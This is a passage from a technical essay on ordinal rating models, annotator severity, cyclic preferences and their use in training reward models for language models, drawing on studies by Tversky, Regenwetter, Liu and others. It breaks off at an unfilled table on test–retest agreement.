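Under proportional odds the ratio would be the same in each row. Here it rises from 1.2 to 2.1, a gap about 1.8 times its standard error, which chance would produce roughly 7% of the time. The usual test compares a model that has a single ratio with one that has a separate ratio for each threshold, to see whether the separate ratios improve the fit by more than chance would. In a very large data set, even a trivial difference between the ratios will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters as well.

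Bürkner and Vuorre also describe two alternatives to the single scale cut by thresholds. A *sequential* model suits categories that people can only reach by passing through the lower ones, such as years of marriage before a divorce. An *adjacent-category* model describes the choice between each category and its neighbour. Bürkner and Vuorre find it hard to think of a natural process behind it and recommend it mainly for its mathematical convenience, but it is used heavily in educational testing.

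### Why average ratings can mislead

A common shortcut is to number the categories 1 to 4 and take the mean. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at every article mentioning "Likert", the standard name for agree–disagree scales, in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated them as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce false differences, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two groups.

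Averaging ratings can put the reply with the lower latent average first. In this example, the thresholds are still −1, 0 and 1, and the latent values follow Thurstone's bell curves. Reply D has a latent average of 1 and a dispersion of 0.5, so nearly all its ratings are 3s and 4s, and its mean rating is 3.48. Reply E has a higher latent average, 1.5, but a dispersion of 3. It gets more 4s than D (57% against 50%), but 20% of its ratings are 1s, so its mean rating is 3.06. More ratings wouldn't correct the order, and Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging over several rating questions doesn't fix such errors either.

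Whether D's win is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. A reply that a fifth of customers find rude may be a worse example of politeness than one that nobody finds rude, regardless of its latent average. Looking only at the mean rating or only at the latent average hides this choice.

The reversal also depends on the unequal dispersions. If every reply has the same noise and every annotator uses the same thresholds, a higher latent value raises the chance of passing every threshold, so with enough ratings the means fall in the right order. This may be why the shortcut often does little harm. Jones (2021), who favours ordinal models, acknowledges that linear regression often loses little when a scale has five or more levels. But Bürkner and Vuorre point out that checking whether the shortcut is safe often requires fitting the ordinal model anyway.

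Even when mean ratings put examples in the right order, they distort the distances between their latent values. In the proportional-odds example, latent values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give mean ratings of 2.82, 3.36 and 3.71. Moving from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the mean by 0.55, but moving from 1.5 to 2.5 raises it by only 0.35, because the ratings cluster at the top of the scale. An apology that adds the same latent politeness to any reply would therefore seem to add more to plain replies than to courteous ones.

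### Strict and lenient annotators

So far every annotator has used the same thresholds. Suppose instead that two annotators see identical amounts of politeness in three of the parcel replies but draw their lines in different places. Leaving noise aside, they would rate the replies like this:

| Reply | Latent politeness | Strict annotator (thresholds 0, 1, 2) | Lenient annotator (thresholds −2, −1, 0) |
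|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

The two annotators rate every reply differently, although neither would ever put C above D. The lenient annotator also gives C and D the same rating, because both lie above the top threshold. If the strict annotator rates only D and the lenient one rates only C, the pooled data rank C above D, which can also happen when one person's standard drifts.

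Examiners have the same problem with essays and oral exams, where a candidate's mark depends partly on who marks it. Their standard tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. The "facets" are the things that affect a mark, such as the candidate, the task and the examiner. For ratings of replies on a single concept, the model is

ln(P(rating = k) / P(rating = k − 1)) = x − c_r − d_k

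Here c_r is the *severity* of annotator r, and d_k describes how hard it is to move from category k − 1 to category k. This is an adjacent-category model, so the same thresholds give different probabilities than they do in McCullagh's formula. With x = 0.5 and d_k values of −1, 0 and 1, an annotator of severity 0 gives an average rating of 2.9, and one of severity 1 gives 2.1.

Severity moves all of an annotator's thresholds by the same amount. Some annotators differ in other ways, such as by avoiding both ends of the scale, so some extended versions of the model give each annotator their own steps d_k. Other extensions let severity change over time.

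The model can only separate an annotator's severity from the quality of the replies if annotators rate some of the same replies. If one person rates the first thousand replies and someone else rates the next thousand, low marks in the first batch could mean a strict annotator or rude replies. Annotators can all rate a shared set, or each can share some replies with the next in a chain. Overlap doesn't help when annotators disagree about the order itself, because the model gives each reply one latent value for everyone. If one annotator ranks reply E lower than others do because they hear sarcasm in it, a difference in severity can't account for that.

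### Thresholds on the strength of a preference

Reward models can apply the same method to comparisons. When annotators judge one reply "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another, the label is an ordered category, and the latent quantity is the difference between the two rewards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* builds a reward model this way. Its labels run from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), so six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven ranges, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards. The loss for each pair is −log P(observed label), where McCullagh's formula gives the probability, with the reward difference in place of x. In the best-performing variant, the thresholds are symmetric, so "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover mirror-image ranges.

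An alternative, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for every threshold that lies on the wrong side of the reward difference. A prediction that is off by three levels therefore receives a larger penalty than one that is off by one.

If the model already places every pair in the right range, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training can increase their scale without limit. Similarly, unanimous comparisons produce infinite distances in the Bradley–Terry model. Penalizing large thresholds limits the scale, so the strength of the penalty partly determines the spread of the rewards.

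The experiments used people's labels, from two public data sets called HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, on which the researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The labels record which reply was better overall and by how much, so they don't test judgments of a single concept. The baselines were three adjustments to the Bradley–Terry loss:

- a margin, which asks for a larger reward difference when the preference is stronger
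- a weight, which makes strong preferences count up to three times as much
- soft labels, which turn each strength into a fixed probability, such as 0.95 or 0.65

The researchers then measured how often each reward model gave the better reply the higher score on two benchmarks. With two data sets and three language models, this gave twelve comparisons, and the symmetric ordinal model beat all three baselines in seven of them. Its largest lead over the best baseline was 4.1 percentage points (84.3% against 80.2%), but in another comparison it trailed by 3.9 points. Each result comes from a single random seed. On this evidence, the ordinal approach looks competitive but does not consistently improve ranking.

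The model does better at predicting how strong a preference people express. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to the finished baseline models gave 16.1% and 48.7% at best. Picking one of the seven labels at random would be exactly right 14% of the time.

The ordinal model also made smaller mistakes. When it ranked a benchmark pair incorrectly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. Some of that difference may come from the penalty on the thresholds, which keeps all the rewards close together.

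A further experiment added simulated errors to the human labels. Randomly moving every label up or down by one level barely changed the benchmark accuracy (84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels). Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. The paper presents the one-level shift as a model of annotators with miscalibrated thresholds, but a strict annotator errs in one direction, not at random. A one-level shift also can't turn "slightly better" into "slightly worse", because it stops at "equal". The result therefore shows that the method tolerates errors about strength, but it is little evidence of how well the method handles annotators with systematically different thresholds. The method assumes that all annotators share one set of thresholds.

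### Labels as shares of a population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoid thresholds by giving each label a number between 0 and 1. "Better" might count as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, "same" as 0.5, and so on down to 0. If Z is that number and Δ is the reward difference, the loss for a pair is

−Z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−Δ)

where σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first reply wins. With only the labels 0 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

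The justification assumes *marginal unbiasedness*, which means that for any pair, the average label across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first reply. If 80% prefer it and the permitted labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when 60% of labels are 1 and 40% are 0.5. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

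Finer labels then have the same average with less noise. In the 80% example, the variance is 0.16 with labels of 0 and 1 and 0.06 with the three labels. With five labels spaced 0.25 apart, it can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels reduce how much a reward model can fit noise.

How much better a reply is differs from how many people prefer it. Almost everyone would call "No, sorry." slightly more polite than "No." If they all choose "slightly better", the average label is 0.75, while the share who prefer the first reply is close to 1. To solve this, Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the reply. This defines the label, but it changes the task from judging politeness to predicting other people's judgments.

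The labels in their experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether people can do this. The researchers used an existing reward model of 27 billion parameters to score the replies in about 80,000 pairs, then generated labels from those scores that satisfy the assumption exactly. They trained two small language models, with ordinary two-way labels as the baseline. On a separate benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose from 76.7% with two labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The larger model's average rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five. The results show what finer labels could add if annotators used them without bias.

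Liu and colleagues argue against adding thresholds for ties and for each additional rating level, because someone would have to tune them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the thresholds instead, and its symmetric model beat the soft-label baseline in eleven of the twelve comparisons on human labels. However, that baseline used arbitrary probabilities, and the annotators were not told to think in terms of population shares.

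### Ranking without thresholds

At each training step, R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, draws one clip of robot behaviour from every rating category and adds up the predicted reward over each clip. It then ranks the clips by these totals, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Ordinary ranks change only when two clips swap places, so they don't provide a useful gradient for training, and R4 uses a smooth approximation to them instead.

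The paper proves that a reward minimises the loss if and only if it scores every clip above all clips from lower categories, assuming that the ratings are error-free, the ranks are exact and the model can represent the true reward. With noisy ratings, the order still holds as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

The main baseline, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), sets fixed boundaries between the categories and pulls each clip's total towards the middle of its category's range. R4 has no such target, so clips with the same rating can have very different totals.

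In most of the experiments, a program derived the ratings from each task's built-in reward. With a fixed set of rated clips, R4 led to faster learning or better final performance than RbRL on all three simulated robot tasks. When the ratings arrived during training, R4 led to faster learning than RbRL and three preference-based methods on three of six tasks, and to higher final performance on four.

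Eight people then rated clips from two simulated tasks. Seven rated an arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. The researchers used 100 ratings per person for each task. Participants received guidance on what counted as good behaviour and chose their own number of categories, which ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person, so they didn't have to reconcile these scales. R4 again did better than RbRL, the only competing method in this part. Its average final score was −27.7 against −44.6 for reaching, where closer to zero is better, and 1,410 against 724 for hopping. An ordinal model with learned thresholds might have closed some of the gap, because it too would avoid the fixed boundaries.

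Participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same built-in reward. The paper treats this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences missing from the built-in reward. Inconsistent judging would produce the same pattern, and only repeat ratings of the same clips by the same people could distinguish these explanations.

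## Whether comparisons on one attribute form a consistent order

### How many cycles noise produces

An annotator's comparisons can contain cycles even when the replies have a clear, fixed order. Suppose that replies D, C and B lie one unit apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, with D the most polite. The annotator picks D over C 73% of the time, C over B 73% and D over B 88%. The cycle D ≻ C, C ≻ B, B ≻ D has a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 ≈ 0.064. The other possible cycle reverses all three answers and has a probability of 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88 ≈ 0.064. About 12.7% of such triads are therefore cyclic.

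The rate depends heavily on the spacing:

| Distance between neighbours | Neighbouring pairs in the right order | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

Uneven spacing can also keep cycles rare. If C and D are equally polite and B is four units below both, the annotator can only guess between C and D. Yet only 1.8% of such triads form a cycle, because a cycle occurs only if B is judged more polite than one of the others. So a low count of cycles doesn't show that annotators can tell every pair apart.

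If an annotator knows the order perfectly but carelessly clicks the wrong reply with probability ε, the expected share of cyclic triads is ε(1 − ε). For example, wrong clicks on 5% of pairs make 4.75% of triads cyclic. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator with the same cycle rate would get 16% of neighbouring pairs wrong.

One cycle can occur more often than its reverse even when people have a consistent order. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) lists several studies that tested whether a predicted cycle occurred more often than its reverse. Under Bradley–Terry the two directions are equally likely, so a surplus of one can look like evidence of a real cycle. But if someone with a consistent order of three examples slips on 5% of comparisons, the cycle that takes one slip occurs 4.5% of the time and the reverse, which takes two, only 0.2%.

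Regenwetter and colleagues also show that the number of cycles can be a poor measure of how far someone's answers are from a consistent order. Suppose someone compares 102 objects numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. Their answers contain one cycle if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, but 100 cycles if it is preferring 0 to 101, even though changing one answer would make the answers consistent in either case.

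### Direct tests with motives and traits

Tyumeneva and Vergeles tested transitivity on one attribute, the importance of different motives for studying. They wrote nine statements covering three motives: interest in the subject ("I am interested in learning"), practical need ("to obtain a diploma") and company ("to meet my friends"). In their first study, 250 university students chose the statement that was more important to them in each of the 27 pairs that combined different motives. The statements form 27 triads with one statement per motive, and on average 5% of these triads were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

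The cycles were concentrated among some of the students. While 152 students had none, the highest individual rate was 44%. Differences between students accounted for about 55% of the variance, whereas the rates for individual triads were all low, ranging from 2% to 9%.

The remaining students need not have a systematic source of error, such as a ranking of motives that changes with the situation. Tyumeneva and Vergeles argue that they must, because they expect purely random errors to be spread evenly over the sample. But students whose motives are close in importance would produce more cycles from the same amount of noise, and so would students who paid less attention. Each pair also belongs to three triads, so one odd answer can create up to three cycles. About 60% of the students who had any cycles had between one and three.

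In the second study, 94 students could also answer "equally important". The average rate of intransitive triads was 4%, against 52% for random answers in this format. The 14 failing patterns (out of 27) are of three types:

- two are full cycles
- six have D ≻ C and C ≻ B, but D and B equal
- six have D equal to C and C equal to B, but D ≻ B

The last type is the coffee-cup pattern, which Luce's semiorder allows. Counting it as a violation therefore confuses a limited ability to tell items apart with the absence of an order. The students' answers are consistent with this concern, because among those with violations, students who said "equally important" more often also had more intransitive triads (correlation 0.74).

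Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, repeated the test with nine statements about interest, outside pressure and lack of motivation, again with an "equal" option. They recruited 252 students and excluded five, four of whom had rated themselves as older than their mothers. They report that 178 of 2,223 triads (8%) were intransitive.

However, the reported number of triads doesn't match the design. According to the paper, each person contributed 27 triads, which would make 6,669 for the remaining 247 people. The paper reports 2,223, which is nine per person. If the 178 violations came from all 27 triads per person, the true rate would be 2.7%, a third of the published figure.

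The same students also compared themselves, their mother and their best friend on age, height and weight. On average, 2.6% of these triads were intransitive, with a maximum of 4% for weight. These attributes certainly have an order, so the errors must come from slips or from not knowing the answer, and 2.6% is roughly the lowest rate to expect for other attributes. The rate for motives was about three times as high if the 8% figure is correct, and about the same if the correct figure is 2.7%. Even a rate of 8% wouldn't show that motives lack an order, because a student and their mother differ greatly in age, and widely spaced items produce few intransitive triads.

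Tyumeneva and colleagues also checked whether the students had read the statements as intended, and 38% had put at least one statement under a different motive from the expected one. They report that these students were more likely to violate transitivity or to use "equal". The evidence for this link is weak, because they give a p-value below 0.01, but their chi-square of 6.52 with three degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09.

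Finally, the students rated the nine statements on a five-point scale. Where their comparisons formed an order, the ratings contradicted it in only 3.8% of cases. But the ratings didn't reliably show who had made intransitive comparisons, since any set of numbers has an order. A developer who collects only ratings therefore can't tell whether the same annotators' comparisons would have been consistent.

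The highest rates of intransitivity come from *Scale Imposition as Quantitative Alchemy* (Morris, Grice and Cox, 2017). In three studies, participants used items from a standard personality questionnaire to compare themselves with people they knew on neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety, anger and similar feelings. Tyumeneva and Vergeles report that 12–25% of the results were intransitive, versus 4% when people compared height and weight. The dissertation *Transitivity and inter-definition consistency of neo neuroticism-domain ratings* used the same kind of comparison for 13 neuroticism constructs and also found frequent intransitivity.

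| Study | Attribute | "Equal" allowed | Intransitive | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyumeneva and Vergeles, first study | Importance of motives | No | 5% | 25% |
| Tyumeneva and Vergeles, second study | Importance of motives | Yes | 4% | 52% |
| Tyumeneva and colleagues | Importance of motives | Yes | 8% (2.7% if each person had 27 triads) | 52% |
| Tyumeneva and colleagues | Age, height, weight | Yes | 2.6% | 52% |
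| Morris and colleagues | Neuroticism | Yes | 12–25% | 52% |

The upper figure for neuroticism is several times the rate for height and weight, but it doesn't indicate guessing, because participants could also answer "equal". Of these tests, the neuroticism studies are probably the closest to an annotator's task, since participants ordered several examples by one psychological attribute that nobody can measure directly. Tyumeneva and Vergeles suggest that people's images of their acquaintances may shift from one comparison to the next. An annotator's impression of reply E could also shift on rereading, but the annotator can still see the reply, whereas participants had to recall a friend's anxiety from memory.

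### How two attributes produce a real cycle

All of the cycles so far could be noise. In 1969 Amos Tversky set out to find cycles that people would produce systematically, and he designed five gambles for the purpose. These are the amounts in the version that Regenwetter and colleagues later converted to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
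| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Tversky thought that some people would ignore small differences in the chance of winning. He described their rule as a *lexicographic semiorder*. If the chances differ by more than a threshold, they pick the gamble with the better chance, and otherwise they pick the one with the bigger prize. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, illustrate the rule with a threshold of 2/24. The chances differ by 1/24 between gambles a and b, and by 2/24 between b and d. Both differences are within the threshold, so the person chooses by prize, taking a over b and b over d. But the chances for a and d differ by 3/24, so the person takes d, which has the better chance. These preferences form a cycle (a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a).

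This person makes no errors and would give the same answers every time. If they apply the rule to all ten pairs, each gamble wins two of its four comparisons, and five of the ten triads are cycles, the most that five items can have. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give all five gambles the same score, as it would for someone who tossed a coin.

A cycle can arise even when the person uses all the information. In Tversky's second model, the *additive difference* model, the person weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advantage of k steps in the chance of winning feels worth k², and an advantage of k steps in the prize feels worth 2.5k. The person then chooses the larger prize when the gambles are one step apart (2.5 against 1) or two steps apart (5 against 4), but the better chance when they are three steps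 apart (9 against 7.5). These choices form the same cycle as before.

Tversky proved that the additive difference model guarantees transitive preferences only in special cases, one of which is when the options differ on a single dimension. This is encouraging for collecting orderings by a concept such as distance from a laptop, which involves no trade-offs. Orderings by politeness are more likely to be inconsistent, because courteous wording and consideration for the customer could act as separate dimensions. Annotators who judge by consideration when it clearly differs, and by wording otherwise, are following a lexicographic semiorder, which can produce intransitive orderings even though they were asked about only one concept.

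### The dispute over Tversky's cycles

Tversky gave 18 students a short pretest and kept the eight who had mostly chosen the bigger prize in neighbouring pairs and the better chance of winning in the extreme pair. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky defined a preference as choosing one gamble more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that preferences defined this way form no cycles, but five of the eight students had significant cycles.

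In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistical test. With the correct version, only one student's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the correction.

They also object to the standard itself. In their example, a professor meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Each choice follows the order of distance from that day's building, and the cycle appears only when the student combines choices made from different buildings.

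Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker claim, that each answer comes from some order but the order may change between answers. In any one order, at most two of the statements x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x can be true. If every answer comes from an order, the three choice rates can't add up to more than 2:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

Researchers call this the *triangle inequality*. The professor's rates add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy it. Rates of 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 2.1, so no mixture of orders can produce them, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

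On this test, one of Tversky's eight students violated the inequality significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 choices per pair. It used three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, a set with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student violated the inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes.

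This is good evidence against widespread fixed cycles, but it doesn't show that the students had usable orders. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice passes the test, because the three rates add up to 1.5. One student's answers about the gambles with equal expected winnings contained 55 cycles in 200 triads, slightly more than the 50 that coin tosses would give on average, yet the test didn't reject the hypothesis that every answer came from some transitive order. Answers that follow a new order on every trial count as transitive in a theory of rational choice, but they are nearly worthless as training data.

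Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak but criticises the method because it can miss intransitivity. Suppose someone makes the three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they answer x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x, and in the other 34 they give the reverse cycle. Every round is intransitive, yet the three choice rates are each 66%, which add up to 1.98 and so pass the test. These rates are almost identical to the professor's. Totals for each pair can't distinguish the two cases, so Birnbaum says researchers should look at which answers occurred together in the same round.

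His alternative is the *true-and-error* model. It assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round, whether or not these form an order, and sometimes answers wrongly. Showing the same pair twice in a round gives the error rate. If the person errs with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so differing answers on 18% of repeated pairs imply an error rate of 10%. With three error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, someone who truly holds x ≻ y ≻ z produces the cycle x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x with probability

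(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃

and someone who truly holds the cycle produces it with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃). The analyst adds up such terms for all possible true preferences and finds the mixture that best explains how often each pattern occurred. In an invented example with 200 rounds, the choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality, but the best mixture of true orders fitted the patterns badly. A mixture with a true cycle in 66% of rounds fitted them almost perfectly.

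Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate preferences from noise. People are slower and less consistent when two options are close in value, so answers that go against their real preferences tend to be slow. The researchers conclude that someone prefers x to y if that person chooses x at least as often as y within every possible time limit, and more often within some. This doesn't require assuming any particular shape for the noise.

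Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. They looked at closed chains of gambles, in which each gamble is compared with the next and the last with the first, and kept the chains for which they could establish every preference. These made up 21% of the chains in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of each person's kept chains in the first experiment and 14% in the second were real cycles.

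One participant chose between pairs of three gambles, a 41% chance of $400 (A), a 38% chance of $425 (B) and a 35% chance of $450 (C). This person chose A over B in 65% of trials, B over C in 90%, and C over A in 60%. These choices follow Tversky's rule with the attributes swapped, since the participant mostly chose the better chance when the prizes differed by $25 and the larger prize when they differed by $50. The response times confirmed all three preferences.

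Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their approach "settles the debate". It assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that a clearer preference always means a faster answer. Their theorem also concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, which the scanner experiment could only estimate from 20 choices per pair. Someone with no preference has about a 50% chance of picking one of the two gambles at least 12 times out of 20, so some of the cycles may be due to chance. But slow, uncertain choices can't explain most of the apparent cycles, because 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the scanner experiment, and 54% in the other experiment, involved only choices that were fast for that person.

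Later reanalyses support a middle position. Ranyard and colleagues report that a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and against the triangle inequality for three. Across four replications, there was strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. Ranyard and colleagues then compared models of the choices themselves. A model that produces cycles fitted well, and better than the alternatives, for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions.

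A substantial minority of people therefore seem to have real cycles in their preferences when they trade off two attributes in gambles designed to produce them. Everyone in these experiments stated an overall preference, so the results suggest that answers to questions such as "which reply is better?" could also form cycles. They are weaker evidence about questions on a single attribute, where trade-offs can cause cycles only if the attribute has parts.

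### Cycles in pooled judgments

The professor's schedule has the same structure as the majority cycle produced by the three annotators, who each ranked replies A, B and E consistently but in different orders, except that days of the week replace annotators. How often a majority cycle arises by chance depends on how much people disagree. If three annotators each rank three replies at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, give a majority cycle. Annotators who mostly agree will produce fewer.

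A majority vote can therefore create cycles, but it can also remove them. Suppose that three annotators share one order and each independently picks the wrong reply on 10% of pairs. About 9% of the triads in each person's answers will be cyclic. The majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of pairs, so only about 2.7% of its triads will be cyclic.

The triangle inequality helps to distinguish disagreement between annotators from real cycles in pooled data. If every annotator has a consistent order, the three rates around a cycle add up to at most 2, so at least one of them must be two thirds or less. For an annotator whose own answers form the cycle, the total is 3. If all three rates are 70%, they add up to 2.1, so at least 10% of the annotators must have answered in a cycle. A total below 2 is inconclusive, as Birnbaum's example shows.

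The direct way to test for a consistent order is to look for cycles in each annotator's answers, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. This requires the same person to judge all three pairs. If a developer gives each pair to a different annotator, nobody can tell whether a cycle came from a slip, disagreement between annotators or one person's changing standard.

### Reward models that allow cycles

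A standard reward model gives each reply one number, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that this assumes preferences that are complete and transitive. Some researchers have built models without this assumption. The *general preference model* represents each reply by a list of numbers, v, and scores a pair as

s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

where W is a matrix that makes s(j, i) = −s(i, j). The score is the log-odds that reply i wins. In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a circle, and it beats any reply that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three replies spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle, because each beats the next.

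Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a limitation of this design. Suppose a fourth reply is better than all three replies in the cycle. On the circle, at most two of the three can lie in the half-turn ahead of it, so it can't beat them all. More dimensions solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which the problem returns. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward r:

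s(i, j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Because the second part is bounded, a large enough r lets a reply beat everything in the cycle.

They base this on a theorem that any set of pairwise scores splits into a part that follows an order and a part that is cyclic. Suppose that reply 1 beats reply 2 by 2 units of log-odds (88% of the time), reply 2 beats reply 3 by 2 units, and reply 1 beats reply 3 by only 1 unit (73%). The average score of each reply, counting a score of 0 against itself, is 1, 0 and −1. These averages give the ordered part, in which reply 1 leads reply 2 by 1 unit, reply 2 leads reply 3 by 1, and reply 1 leads reply 3 by 2. Subtracting these gaps from the original scores leaves a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by 1 unit. The majority choices are still transitive, so data can have a cyclic part without a cycle in the majority choices. Because of the cyclic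 part, the data violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require reply 1 to beat reply 3 at least 88% of the time.

Huang and colleagues first built artificial preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned these faster and more accurately than the general preference model. They then trained all the models on a public set of overall preferences and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model usually picks the best of four responses. With a language model of 2 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%, the better of two general preference models 56.4% and the hybrid 57.6%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%.

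These gains are too small to show that human preferences contain many cycles. Removing a constraint on the size of v changed the larger model's score by −1.0 to +0.6 points, depending on the number of dimensions, and these changes are about as large as its whole advantage over Bradley–Terry. Also, a benchmark that scores models on finding the best response tests the ordered part of a model, so a model can improve on it without representing cycles.

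The extra flexibility also weakens the guarantee on accuracy when a scalar reward would have been enough. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) works out an example with K responses and n annotations for each pair, in which the true win rates follow a scalar reward exactly. An unrestricted model, which doesn't assume a scalar, has to estimate each win rate from that pair's n annotations alone, while a scalar model can use every comparison that involves either response. The guaranteed limit on the largest error is higher for the unrestricted model by a factor that grows with √K. For a 95% guarantee, the paper's formulas give a factor of about 1.9 with ten responses and 6 with a hundred.

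Formenti and colleagues argue that larger errors give a chatbot in training more mistakes to exploit. They call the argument heuristic, and it probably overstates the problem for models used in practice. Their unrestricted estimator learns nothing about one pair from another, whereas the hybrid model computes every score from one shared language model. The comparison also assumes that there are no cycles, which would give a scalar model an error that more annotations can't remove.

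In the same example, with ten responses and 20 annotations per pair, the estimated win rate of an evenly matched pair is typically off by about 11 percentage points if the model treats the pair separately, and by 5 points if it fits a scalar. The scalar is therefore more accurate unless the cyclic part shifts the pair's win rate by more than about 10 points. With 200 annotations per pair, this break-even point falls to about 3 points.

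## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

An annotator's answers can fit a single order without contradiction today and fit a different one next week. To check for this, researchers have the same people judge the same examples again. The share of answers that match is the *test–retest agreement*, which also gives an estimate of how noisy each answer was.

### What two answers reveal about one

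Suppose an annotator compares replies C and D on two occasions, and each time gives their usual answer with probability p. The usual answer is the one they would give more often over many repeats, and it may be wrong. As in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Otherwise they match, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator gives their usual answer 80% of the time, they will give it twice 64% of the time and the other answer twice 4% of the time, for an agreement rate of 68%. An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies that a single answer is the usual one 80% of the time. The agreement rate is lower because a mismatch can come from a slip on either occasion. An agreement rate of 50% implies that each answer is a coin toss.

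The formula assumes that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer and repeat it raise the agreement without judging any better. If they do this on a fifth of the pairs, an agreement of 68% implies a p of only 0.72.

The estimate of 0.8 also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the annotator always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs, because they are easy, and guesses on the rest. The agreement is still 68%, but the average chance of the usual answer is 0.68. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement gives an average between these two figures.

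Finally, the formula allows only two answers. If "equal" is a third option, people can also switch to or from it, and a move from "slightly better" to "equal" may count as a mismatch even though it is a much smaller change than a reversal.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like chatbot replies that draw on personal details from earlier conversations. For questions from their own ChatGPT history, participants compared a reply that used such details with one that didn't. They could call either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or answer "about the same". Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

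| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
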